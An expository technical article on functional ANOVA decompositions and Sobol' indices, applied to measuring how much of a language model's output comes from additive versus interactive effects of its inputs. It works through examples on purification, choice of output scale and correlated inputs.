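# Functional ANOVA decompositions for separating additive and interactive computation in language models

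## Main effects, interactions and how a function's variance is divided

Functional analysis of variance (functional ANOVA, or fANOVA) is a method for writing a function of several inputs as a sum of simpler functions. The sum contains a constant, one term for each input alone, and terms for pairs, triples and larger groups of inputs acting jointly. Statisticians developed it for experiments and computer simulations, and it later became the basis of predictive models simple enough for people to read, notably in medicine. Researchers now apply it to language models to find out how much of a model's answer is a sum of contributions from individual inputs and how much depends on combinations of inputs.

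The balance between main effects and interactions determines how complex an explanation of a model's answer must be. Suppose a model rates film reviews, and every word raises or lowers the rating by a fixed amount. A list of words with their amounts then explains the ratings completely. If "not" reverses the effect of "good", the list must also cover combinations of words. Ten words give ten single terms and 1,013 possible joint terms.

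A main effect is the part of a function's variation that depends on one input alone. An interaction is the part that depends on several inputs jointly and remains after subtracting all the simpler terms. A term's order is the number of inputs it depends on.

### From a language model to a function

A language model splits its input text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Each layer updates the list at every position using information from earlier positions, so in "not good", the numbers at "good" can come to reflect the "not". Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. From the activations at the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

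As it stands, this is a function of arbitrary text, and nobody can average over all text. An experimenter therefore picks a few things to vary, keeps the rest fixed and records a number. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, vary three months in a prompt about the dates of a conference and leave the surrounding sentence alone. With twelve months per slot, the model becomes a function of three inputs with 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations, few enough to run them all. The inputs can also be words that the experimenter shows or hides, or parts of the network that the experimenter switches on or off. The output can be the logit of one answer, the gap between two logits, or an activation. (An activation is a whole list of numbers, but the method works on each number separately.)

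These choices affect what counts as an interaction. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, 2026) point out that recoding one many-valued input as several yes/no variables, a routine step in data analysis, creates fictitious interactions among the new variables. A slot that can hold any of twelve months should therefore count as one input with twelve values.

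Whether inputs interact also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two clues each add 2 to the gap between the logits of "positive" and "negative", starting from a tie. Their effects are additive on the logit scale, but the probability of "positive" is 50% with neither clue, 88% with one and 98% with both. The first clue therefore adds 38 percentage points and the second adds only 10, an interaction that comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

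*Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, splits activations into main effects and an interaction. It reports an interaction below 0.01 at layer 0, rising to as much as 0.24 in later layers, and attributes the low initial value to the model not yet having taken in enough context.

### Successive averaging

One more ingredient is necessary: a reference distribution, which specifies how often each input value occurs. Assume for now that the inputs vary independently of one another. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, then obtains the terms by averaging, starting from the simplest:

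f₀ = E(f)

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E(f | xᵢ) − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E(f | xᵢ, xⱼ) − f₀ − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ)

Here the constant term E(f) is the average of the function over all inputs, and E(f | xᵢ) is its average over all the other inputs while xᵢ is held at one value. The main effect of xᵢ is E(f | xᵢ) minus E(f). A pairwise interaction is the average with both inputs held fixed, minus the constant and the two main effects. Higher-order terms are defined the same way, by subtracting all the lower-order terms for the same inputs. A function of d inputs has 2ᵈ terms, and they add up to the function exactly because the last term is defined as the function minus all the others.

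Every term except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This condition makes the terms unique. Without it, one could move amounts between main effects and interactions and get contradictory accounts of the same function.

The condition also makes the terms orthogonal, which means that the product of two different terms averages to zero. To see why, note that two different terms must differ in at least one input, which occurs in one of them and is absent from the other. Averaging over that input first turns the product into zero. So when one squares f − f₀ and takes the average, all the cross products disappear and only the squares are left:

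D = D₁ + … + D_d + D₁₂ + D₁₃ + … + D₁₂…d

D is the variance of the function, and each component on the right is the average square of one term. This variance identity holds in this simple form only for independent inputs. When inputs are correlated, the cross products generally don't average to zero, and the shares need a more careful definition.

### Four phrases, worked through

A hypothetical sentiment model gives "good" a logit of +2, "bad" −2, "not good" −1 and "not bad" +1. Its two inputs are the adjective and whether "not" is present, and all four phrases are equally likely.

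The four logits add up to 0, so the constant is 0. The two phrases with "good" average (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, and the two with "bad" average −0.5, so the main effect of the adjective is ±0.5. The phrases without "not" average (2 − 2)/2 = 0, and the phrases with it also average 0, so negation has no main effect. Subtracting these terms from each logit leaves the interaction.

| Phrase | Logit | Constant | Adjective | Negation | Interaction |
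|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | +2 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| bad | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| not good | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| not bad | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |

The variance of the logits is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The adjective contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and the interaction contributes 1.5² = 2.25, which sum to 2.5, as the identity requires. The additive share, the fraction of the variance due to the main effects, is 0.25/2.5, or 10%.

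An additive summary of this model gives +0.5 to any phrase containing "good" and −0.5 to any phrase containing "bad", so it has the wrong sign for both negated phrases and badly understates the other two.

A quicker way to find the effects in a table like this one is to code each input as +1 or −1. If a is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and n is +1 without "not" and −1 with it, the logit is 0.5a + 1.5an, and the coefficients are the effects. Statisticians call this effect coding. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) note in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that it coincides with fANOVA when all combinations have equal weight.

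The additive share depends on how the phrases are weighted, so a percentage of this kind means little without its reference distribution. If "not" appeared in only one phrase in ten, still independently of the adjective, the adjective's main effect would be ±1.7 and the additive share of the same four logits would be 78%.

### Sobol' indices

Dividing each variance component by the total gives the Sobol' indices, which bear the name of the mathematician who introduced them:

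Sᵢ = Dᵢ / D, Sᵢⱼ = Dᵢⱼ / D, and so on.

The indices are never negative and sum to 1, so one can treat them as shares. The additive share is the sum of the first-order indices, S₁ + … + S_d. Sobol′ also proves that if one keeps only the terms up to a given order, the average squared error, as a fraction of the function's variance, is exactly 1 minus the sum of the indices of the terms kept. For the four phrases, an approximation by main effects has an error of 0.9. No other additive function does better under the same distribution, so the additive share is also the highest R² (the usual measure of fit, with 1 for a perfect match) that any additive description could reach.

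Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol’ indices*, distinguishes a lower and an upper index for each input. The lower index is the share of the variance due to the input's main effect alone, and the upper index is the share due to all terms that involve the input. In the example, the lower and upper indices are 0 and 0.9 for negation, and 0.1 and 1 for the adjective. Ranking the two inputs by their main effects would wrongly suggest that "not" has no influence, although terms that involve it account for nine tenths of the variance.

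The upper indices of all inputs add up to more than 1 whenever there are interactions, because each interaction counts once for every input in it. Owen calls this sum the mean dimension, which is the average order of the terms, weighted by their variance. It is 1 for an additive function and 1.9 for the four phrases, close to the maximum of 2.

Most functions have too many input combinations to enumerate. Arora and colleagues list this as a limitation of their design, since a fourth month in the prompt would raise the number of runs from 1,728 to 20,736. Sobol′ found a way to estimate the indices from random samples without first computing the terms, which he regarded as the real breakthrough. For a lower index, one runs the function on pairs of inputs that share xᵢ and differ at random in everything else. The covariance of the two outputs is Dᵢ. For an upper index, one redraws only xᵢ and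 takes half the average squared change in the output.

The second rule also gives 0.9 in the toy example. Redrawing negation at random changes the phrase half the time, and each change moves the logit by 3, so the average squared change is 4.5. Half of that is 2.25, which is 0.9 of the total variance of 2.5.

### From experiments to readable models

Owen traces the analysis of variance to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie, who split the variance of a measured quantity among experimental factors on a grid. Most writers credit Wassily Hoeffding with extending the method from grids to functions. According to *Wassily Hoeffding*, a biographical memoir by Nicholas Fisher and Willem van Zwet, his decomposition of an arbitrary function came in a 1961 paper that he never published. Most writers instead date it to 1948 and cite his *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*,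 which concerns U-statistics (averages of a function over all selections of a few observations from a sample).

Sobol′ derived the same decomposition differently in 1969, by expanding a function in a fixed set of basis functions and then grouping the terms that involve the same inputs. Sobol' (1990) later added the sensitivity estimates in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*. Engineers and modellers used these to decide which inputs of a simulation to focus on and which they could safely hold constant.

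Statisticians, meanwhile, used low-order terms to fit models to data. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, studied approximating an unknown regression function by sums of functions of only a few variables each. Giles Hooker then brought the decomposition to machine learning. In 2004 Hooker used sums of variance components to measure how much would be lost by dropping all of a black-box function's interactions that contain a given set of inputs, and in 2007 extended the decomposition to dependent inputs.

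The readable models that grew out of this tradition restrict the order of the terms from the start. A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts an outcome by adding up one curve per input:

g(x) = g₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d)

For a yes/no outcome, the curves add up to a logit. A reader can plot each curve and see, for example, how predicted risk changes with age. A GA2M adds a limited number of pairwise terms gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ), which a reader can inspect as two-dimensional maps. In *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, Hu, Nair and colleagues (2023) write that machine learning researchers have rediscovered these low-order models and now fit them with boosted trees and neural networks.

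The Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used method, has two stages. It first cycles through the inputs, fitting small decision trees that each use one input to predict the remaining errors. It then does the same with pairs of inputs, starting from the errors left by the main effects. Fifty inputs make 1,225 pairs, too many to fit carefully, so a quick filter ranks the pairs beforehand. For each pair, the filter divides the plane of the two inputs into four quadrants, fits a constant in each, and measures how much the error falls. Only the top pairs enter the second stage. The fitted terms must then be adjusted, a step called purification, to satisfy the averaging conditions of fANOVA.

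A GAM is additive by design, whereas fANOVA applies to any function and measures how far it is from additive. Hu and colleagues justify low-order models by experience with tabular data such as loan or hospital records, where terms of order one and two often capture most of the structure, but there is no comparable experience with text. Ferrere and colleagues, who also work with tabular data, call the constant and main effects the "explainable" part of a function and everything else the residual. For the four phrases above, that residual would be 90% of the variance.

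### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers want an explanation of a model to be faithful, which can mean that it reproduces the model's outputs, matches the internal causes of those outputs, or is true of the world. fANOVA by itself provides only the first kind of faithfulness.

By construction, the full set of functional ANOVA terms reproduces every output exactly, and a truncated set reproduces them with an error that can be calculated in advance from the Sobol' indices. This guarantee covers only inputs in the reference distribution, so the table of four phrases can't be used to predict the logit of "hardly good". The guarantee is also weaker when researchers cannot compute the terms and instead fit a surrogate, a simpler function trained on the model's outputs. Hu and colleagues warn that surrogates are approximations and may not be true to the original model, so researchers have to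 measure the fit.

The decomposition can't identify a function's internal mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. One sentiment program might store the four phrases with their logits in a table. Another might look up the adjective's score and multiply it by −½ whenever it finds "not". Both give +2, −2, −1 and +1, so both have the same decomposition, with the same 10% additive share. A high additive share doesn't prove that the mechanism is additive either. Sobol′ calculates the indices for a function that multiplies eight factors, two of which vary a lot and six a little. The main effects account for about 78% of the variance, even though the function never adds its inputs together.

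Applying the method to activations brings it closer to the mechanism, but does not establish which interactions the model relies on. Arora and colleagues found interactions between pairs of months that had a clear geometric structure inside the model, but removing two of these from the activations hardly changed the model's accuracy. Without this intervention, the decomposition would have suggested that all of the interactions mattered.

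A functional ANOVA decomposition is as exact for a model that rates "not good" at +3 as for a sensible model, so checking whether a model is right about the world requires data from the world. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) builds this distinction into its definitions. One score measures how much of the variance in the model's predictions a set of inputs accounts for. Another, which is the only one of the two to use the actual outcome, measures how much the set reduces the prediction error.

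Readers can draw wrong conclusions if they treat a model's terms as causes, even when the model fits real data well. Lengerich and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a GAM trained on medical records linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The term correctly described the model and a pattern in the records, but it is a poor reason to think that asthma protects anyone.

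## AND and OR: one function, contradictory explanations

Without the averaging conditions of functional ANOVA, one can move amounts between main effects and interactions and leave every prediction unchanged. This is possible even with two yes/no inputs.

Consider a function of X₁ and X₂ that equals +0.25 when the inputs differ and −0.25 when they are the same. This is XOR, or "exclusive or", shifted so that its average is zero. Lengerich and colleagues write it as a sum in four ways, two of which look like opposites:

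- **AND account:** the constant is 0.25. Each input contributes +0.25 when it is 1 and −0.25 when it is 0. The interaction is −1 when both inputs are 1, and otherwise 0.
- **OR account:** the constant is −0.75. Each input contributes −0.25 when it is 1 and +0.25 when it is 0. The interaction is +1 when at least one input is 1, and otherwise 0.

| X₁, X₂ | Output | AND account | OR account |
|---|---|---|---|
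| 0, 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 | −0.75 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 |
| 0, 1 | +0.25 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 | −0.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 |
| 1, 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 0 | −0.75 − 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 |
| 1, 1 | −0.25 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 | −0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 1 |

Someone who plots the main effects will conclude that each input raises the output if they use the AND account, but that each input lowers it if they use the OR account. No data could decide between the two accounts, because they make the same predictions. This happens because the model has nine adjustable numbers (one constant, two values for each main effect and four for the interaction) to describe only four outputs.

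Numerical inputs have the same problem. *SCAN* (2026), which introduces a neural network for fitting functional ANOVA models, gives this example:

x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The main effect of x₁ slopes upwards in the form on the left and downwards in the form on the right. One can also write the function as (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, a form with no main effects. If the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, fANOVA selects the form on the left, and the interaction accounts for a third of the variance.

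Lengerich and colleagues point out that a general preference for main effects over interactions would exclude the versions of XOR without main effects, but would give no reason to choose between the AND and OR accounts.

These ambiguities arise routinely in models built from decision trees. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) turns such a model into a sum of terms by assigning each leaf to the set of inputs on the path that leads to it. A leaf reached by splitting on age and then on blood pressure goes into the table for that pair, even if the two effects simply add up. The raw interaction tables therefore contain a good deal of main effect. Lengerich and colleagues examined a tree model of Californian house prices and found that, in the raw interaction of latitude and longitude, the highest prices were in the Pacific Ocean. This peak disappeared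 once they moved the main effects out of the interaction.

### What AND and OR have in common

When the function is AND itself and all four input combinations are equally likely, the output is 1 in one case out of four, so the constant is 0.25. The average output is 0.5 when X₁ is 1 and 0 when X₁ is 0, so X₁ has a main effect of ±0.25, as does X₂. Subtracting the constant and both main effects from the output leaves an interaction of +0.25 when the inputs are equal and −0.25 when they differ.

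The same steps for OR give a constant of 0.75 and the same main effects, but an interaction of −0.25 when the inputs are equal and +0.25 when they differ. With s₁ and s₂ equal to +1 when the corresponding input is 1 and −1 when it is 0:

AND = ¼ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂

OR = ¾ + ¼s₁ + ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂

Each of the three varying terms has variance 1/16, out of a total of 3/16. In both functions, the interaction therefore accounts for a third of the variance and the additive terms account for two thirds.

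Lengerich and colleagues conclude that AND and OR have identical interactions, and that both are XOR modified by main effects. The interactions do have the same shape and strength, but the paper's own formulas give them opposite signs, which matters for interpretation. The interaction is positive in AND, where an input has an effect only if the other is present, as with two pieces of evidence that are useless separately. It is negative in OR, where an input has an effect only if the other is absent, as with two pieces of evidence that make each other redundant.

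An additive share of two thirds can also understate how well the additive part predicts the output. Without its interaction, AND becomes −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, and rounding each value to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives the right answer for every input. Rounding also works for OR, but not for XOR, which has no main effects.

### Purification, step by step

Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm starts from any version of a model whose terms are tables and ends with the fANOVA version. For a pairwise interaction it works as follows:

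1. For each row of the interaction table, compute the weighted average of the cells, using the frequency of each input combination as the weight.
2. Subtract that average from every cell in the row, and add it to the main effect of the input that defines the rows.
3. Do the same for the columns and the other main effect.
4. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
5. Subtract the average of each main effect from that effect and add it to the constant.

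Each subtraction comes with an equal addition elsewhere, so the predictions never change.

Suppose a tree model has stored AND entirely as an interaction, with a constant of 0 and no main effects. With equal weights, the calculation is short enough to do by hand:

| Step | Cell 0,0 | Cell 0,1 | Cell 1,0 | Cell 1,1 | Amounts moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Rows (X₁) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 and 0.5 to the main effect of X₁ |
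| Columns (X₂) | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 and +0.25 to the main effect of X₂ |
| Main effects | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 from the main effect of X₁ to the constant |

The rows still average zero after the column step, so the row and column steps do not need repeating. The last step changes the main effect of X₁ from 0 and 0.5 to −0.25 and +0.25. The result is the decomposition of AND derived above.

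With three or more inputs, the algorithm starts with the highest-order tables. It moves the averages of a three-way table into the pairwise tables, then the averages of the pairwise tables into the main effects. The order matters because a pairwise table purified first would have to be purified again after the three-way averages were added to it. Table size limits the algorithm in practice. A four-way table with 100 intervals per input has 100 million cells, and Yang and colleagues find purification difficult and sometimes impossible for interactions of four or more inputs.

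Another option is to impose the conditions during training. *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model* (2025) does this by requiring each neural component to sum to zero, whereas *SCAN* corrects its components after fitting.

### Convergence and correctness

Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass over rows and columns is enough under uniform weights. The column step subtracts the column averages from each row. With equal weights, the mean of those averages is the mean of the whole table, which the row step has already set to zero, so each row's mean stays zero. The same reasoning applies to any independent inputs, because every row then weights the columns in the same proportions.

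Dependent inputs require more passes. If the two inputs of AND agree 80% of the time, and 0 and 1 are still equally common, the row averages are +0.096 and −0.096 after the first pass. Each further row or column step reduces the remaining averages to 60% of their previous size.

For general weights, Lengerich and colleagues state that the remainder at least halves at every iteration. Reaching a tolerance ε would then take at most log₂(M⁰/ε) iterations, where M⁰ is the total amount to be moved at the start. In their simulations with random tables and weights, the first iteration moved nearly everything.

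But the guaranteed halving does not hold when the inputs are strongly dependent. If two yes/no inputs are each "yes" half the time and agree 99% of the time, each step removes only 2% of the remainder. Reducing the remainder a thousandfold then takes about 340 steps, rather than the ten the formula implies. The number of steps still grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, but the rate depends on how closely the inputs are related.

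The algorithm gives the right answer because only one set of terms adds up to the function and satisfies the averaging conditions. If there were two such sets, the differences between their corresponding terms would sum to zero everywhere. If the inputs are independent, averaging this sum over both inputs leaves only the difference between the constants, so the constants must be equal. Averaging over X₂ alone then shows that the two main effects of X₁ are equal, and averaging over X₁ alone shows the same for X₂. The interactions must also be equal, because their difference is the only term left in the sum.

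The decomposition can also be unique when inputs are dependent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) state this in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* for continuous inputs on a bounded box, provided the inputs' density is finite and nowhere close to zero. Ferrere and colleagues prove it for categorical inputs when every combination of values can occur.

Because the decomposition is unique, one can process the slices in any order, and average several models before or after purifying them, with the same result. But it is unique only for a given set of weights, and different weights can give the same model different main effects. The weights are also often unknown, so *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) estimates the terms of a tree model directly from a sample of data.

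### Additive on which scale?

Purification determines how to divide up a given output, but someone still has to choose the output. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Their product is

X₁X₂ = ¼ + ½(X₁ − ½) + ½(X₂ − ½) + (X₁ − ½)(X₂ − ½)

and the last term, the interaction, carries one seventh of the variance. The logarithm of the product is log X₁ + log X₂, which has no interaction. Lengerich and colleagues checked that their algorithm handles this correctly by purifying mixtures of the two:

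Y = (1 − λ) log(X₁X₂) + λX₁X₂

They found no interaction at λ = 0. At every other value, the interaction had the same shape and grew stronger with λ, as expected if only the product contributes to it.

A language model's logits and probabilities are related in a similar way. In the earlier example, two clues each add 2 to a logit difference. If the difference starts at 0, the clues look redundant in probabilities, like OR. If it starts at −4, the probability goes from 2% to 12% to 50%, so the first clue adds 10 percentage points and the second adds 38. The clues now look mutually dependent, like AND, although they are still additive in logits. Anyone who claims that two words reinforce each other in a model should therefore report the scale they used to measure the effect.

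Changing the scale can't remove every interaction, because a strictly increasing transformation preserves the order of the outputs. If "not" lowers the score of "good" and raises the score of "bad", it still does so after any such transformation, and no sum of separate effects can reproduce that.

### Sums and products

The logarithm works on X₁X₂ because the function is a product of one factor per input. Such functions are multiplicatively separable:

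f(x) = h₁(x₁) × h₂(x₂) × … × h_d(x_d)

In an additive function, changing one input adds the same amount to the output whatever the other inputs are. In a separable function, the change multiplies the output by the same factor instead (leaving aside outputs of zero). A two-by-two table is additive if f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0, and separable if f(1,1) × f(0,0) = f(1,0) × f(0,1). AND is separable but not additive. OR is neither, although it is 1 minus a product, 1 − (1 − X₁)(1 − X₂).

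A product can be easy to describe and still have a complicated fANOVA. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, simulate data from the function

x₁² × x₂ × (1 + x₃)

with independent, normally distributed inputs, where x₃ has an average of −1. The last factor then averages zero, so x₁ has no main effect. All the models that Liu and Hiabu fitted gave nearly flat curves for the average prediction at each value of x₁. Yet the terms that include x₁ carry two thirds of the function's variance, and the additive share is only about 10%. Three short factors describe completely what fANOVA spreads over one main effect, two pairwise interactions and a three-way interaction.

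Liu and Hiabu instead propose a model made of products, called Tensor Separation Learning. Each stage fits the difference between two products to the errors left by the previous stages. Every factor is a positive function of one input, so it can amplify or dampen its product but not reverse its sign. Averaging a product over all inputs but one gives the remaining factor multiplied by a constant. That constant is positive because the factors are, so a factor can't vanish from the plots as the main effect of x₁ did. In the simulation, the separate curves for the two products recovered the quadratic influence of x₁.

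On a dataset about social mobility that is known to be additive in logarithms, Liu and Hiabu's model had a typical error of 9.5. The Explainable Boosting Machine and several tree ensembles had errors between 17.7 and 21.7, and an older separable model had an error of 7.7. Part of the gap is probably due to the choice of scale, since an additive model of the logarithm would have the same form as a product. Liu and Hiabu recommend the Explainable Boosting Machine for largely additive problems.

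The factors in a product are not unique either. Doubling one factor and halving another leaves the product unchanged, although fixing the average size of each factor removes this ambiguity. Another ambiguity remains when some input combinations never occur. If all the data lie in two opposite corners of the grid, one can rescale the factors separately in each corner without changing any prediction for the data. Noise adds to the ambiguity because different factors can fit almost equally well. Liu and Hiabu call non-uniqueness the main limitation of their method and caution against treating the fitted factors as the true ones.

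### Five genetic models, one interaction strength

In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) tested whether random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, can find interactions between genes. They simulated 1,000 people with 100 genetic variants each. Two of the variants followed one of five interaction models, five had separate effects on disease risk, and 93 had no effect. The effects were additive in logits, so two variants that each multiplied the odds of disease by 1.5 did not interact if together they multiplied the odds by 2.25.

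Wright and colleagues distinguished capturing an interaction, which means ranking the two variants involved as important, from detecting it, which means ranking the pair as an interaction. They found that the forests generally captured interactions, but none of the pairwise importance measures detected them reliably. In almost all scenarios, these measures flagged the pair more often when the two variants had only separate effects than when they had only an interaction.

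Lengerich and colleagues then purified the five models, treating each variant as present or absent with equal probability. In the table below, each main effect is the average difference a variant's presence makes, the interaction is the coefficient of s₁s₂, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Original coefficients (variant 1, variant 2, product) | Purified main effects | Purified interaction | Interaction's share of variance |
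|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.25 | 33% |
| Modifier | 0, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | +0.25 | 9% |
| No interaction | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Redundant | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 | 33% |
| Synergistic | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | +0.25 | 5% |

The "interaction only" model is AND, and the "redundant" model is OR. The four models with an interaction all have interactions of equal magnitude, though not all of the same sign. Their main effects differ, and are three times as large in the "synergistic" model as in the "interaction only" model. Lengerich and colleagues therefore interpret the simulation more optimistically, concluding that among equally strong interactions, random forests favour those between variants with strong main effects.

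The simulated variants were actually counts of 0, 1 or 2 copies, and the rarer version of the gene had a frequency of 20% or 40%. The interactions remain equally strong under these weights, but the main effects change. Raising the frequency from 20% to 40% doubles the main effect per copy in the "interaction only" model, from 0.4 to 0.8 times the original coefficient, and cuts it from 0.6 to 0.2 in the "redundant" model. This fits an otherwise odd result from Wright and colleagues. When they made the interacting variants more common, the forests captured them more often in almost every case, but one of the two importance measures then almost never placed both variants in the top ten for the "redundant" model.

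The optimistic conclusion applies to capturing interactions but does little to help detect them. A measure that ranks a pair with no interaction above a pair with a real one is responding to main effects, and purifying the models that generated the data does not change that.

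## Correlated inputs: how the reference distribution changes the result

When "not" became rarer, the additive share of the four sentiment phrases rose from 10% to 78%. For AND, one can work out exactly how the share depends on the frequencies of the inputs. Let its two inputs be independent, and let each equal 1 with probability p. The output is x₁x₂, which averages p² overall and px₁ for a fixed x₁. Hence:

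main effect of x₁ = p(x₁ − p)

interaction = x₁x₂ − p² − p(x₁ − p) − p(x₂ − p) = (x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)

Each input has variance p(1 − p), so each main effect has variance p³(1 − p) and the interaction has variance p²(1 − p)². The total variance is p²(1 − p²), and the interaction's share of it is (1 − p)/(1 + p), which falls as p rises. OR is AND with 0 and 1 swapped, so its interaction share rises with p.

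| Probability that each input is 1 | Interaction's share, AND | Interaction's share, OR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 82% |

At p = 0.9 the second input of AND is nearly always present, so the first nearly always has its effect and appears to act alone. At p = 0.1 the second input is usually absent, so the first usually has no effect. The function is the same in every row, and f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) equals 1 for every value of p. If a model is reported to be 95% additive, that may be mostly because its inputs were usually present.

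### Three ways to leave an input out

Correlated inputs bring a further choice. Every term of the decomposition depends on what the function gives when only some inputs are known, and there are several ways to fill in the rest. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three:

- **Baseline:** set the unknown inputs to fixed reference values.
- **Marginal:** draw the unknown inputs from their own distribution, ignoring the known ones.
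- **Conditional:** draw the unknown inputs from their distribution given the known ones.

Suppose a model predicts salary from age and years of work experience, and we know only that the person is 20. The baseline version might fix experience at ten years. The marginal version averages over everyone's experience, including that of people who have worked for thirty years. The conditional version averages over the experience of 20-year-olds. All three then subtract the lower-order terms as before.

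The marginal and conditional versions agree when the inputs are independent. The baseline version then agrees with them too if the function is a sum of products, like AND, and the reference values are the averages of the inputs. Otherwise the result depends strongly on the baseline. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, AND has no main effects, only the interaction x₁x₂. With a baseline of 1, it has main effects x₁ − 1 and x₂ − 1 and the interaction (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂). The baseline version takes the least compute because it needs one run of the model for each set of known inputs, whereas the other two need an average over many runs.

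### A sum that seems to interact

Let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the function be simply F = x₁ + x₂. The marginal version gives main effects x₁ and x₂ and no interaction. In the conditional version, knowing x₁ also reveals something about x₂, whose expected value is ρx₁. So:

f₁ = E(F | x₁) = (1 + ρ)x₁

f₂ = E(F | x₂) = (1 + ρ)x₂

f₁₂ = F − f₁ − f₂ = −ρ(x₁ + x₂)

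Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, use this example to show that the conditional version can produce an interaction term for a function that has no interaction. The main effects count the shared information twice, and the interaction term subtracts the excess. The variance of this term is ρ² times that of F, or 81% of it at ρ = 0.9.

The conditional version can even give an effect to an input that the model ignores. If F = x₁, then x₂ still gets a main effect of ρx₂, because it predicts x₁. Fumagalli and colleagues tested this with four normal inputs, one of which did not appear in the formula:

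2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused input had about as large a main effect as the others. In the plotted case, where every input equals 1, the formula gives main effects of 6.4 for the unused input and 6.5 for each of the others.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, make a case for the conditional version, objecting that the baseline and marginal versions emphasise the algebra of a model over the statistics of its data. They also interpret the spurious interaction, calling an interaction term synergy if its covariance with the function is positive and redundancy if it is negative. The term −ρ(x₁ + x₂) is therefore redundancy whenever ρ is positive. Their example from real data is a forest cover dataset, in which altitude and soil type both predict the species of tree but are correlated, since alpine soils occur only high up.

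That is useful information about a dataset, but it is the wrong measure of how much of a model's computation is additive, because a program that only adds its inputs would not count as additive.

The marginal version gives a cleaner answer but averages over implausible inputs. At ρ = 0.9, if x₁ is 2, x₂ falls below zero about twice in 100,000 cases, yet the marginal average gives such cases half the weight. A model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary, since it had almost no training data of that kind. The terms also no longer average to zero; for the product x₁x₂, both marginal main effects are the constant −ρ.

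### Hooker's condition

Hooker's generalized fANOVA uses the inputs' real joint distribution and doesn't fill in missing inputs. It requires each term to be orthogonal to every function that uses only some of that term's inputs. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ must therefore be uncorrelated with any function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone. Researchers call this condition hierarchical orthogonality, and the purification algorithm enforces it.

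For x₁ + x₂, the terms x₁, x₂ and an interaction of zero satisfy the condition, and no other terms do unless the correlation is perfect.

The main effects need not be orthogonal. At ρ = 0.9 the variance of x₁ + x₂ is 3.8, of which each input contributes 1 and their covariance contributes 1.8. The decomposition does not assign that 1.8 to either input. With three or more inputs, the interaction of x₁ and x₂ can also be correlated with the main effect of x₃, which makes even the split between additive and interactive variance ambiguous. One can still report the R² of the best additive fit, which remains well defined.

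| Version | Main effect of x₁ in x₁ + x₂ | Interaction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at 0 | x₁ | 0 | Depends on one reference point |
| Marginal | x₁ | 0 | Uses implausible inputs |
| Conditional | (1 + ρ)x₁ | −ρ(x₁ + x₂) | Mixes the effects of correlated inputs |
| Generalized | x₁ | 0 | Main effects overlap |

Correlation can also hide an interaction. Applied to the product x₁x₂, Hooker's condition gives each input a main effect of

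ρ/(1 + ρ²) × (xᵢ² − 1)

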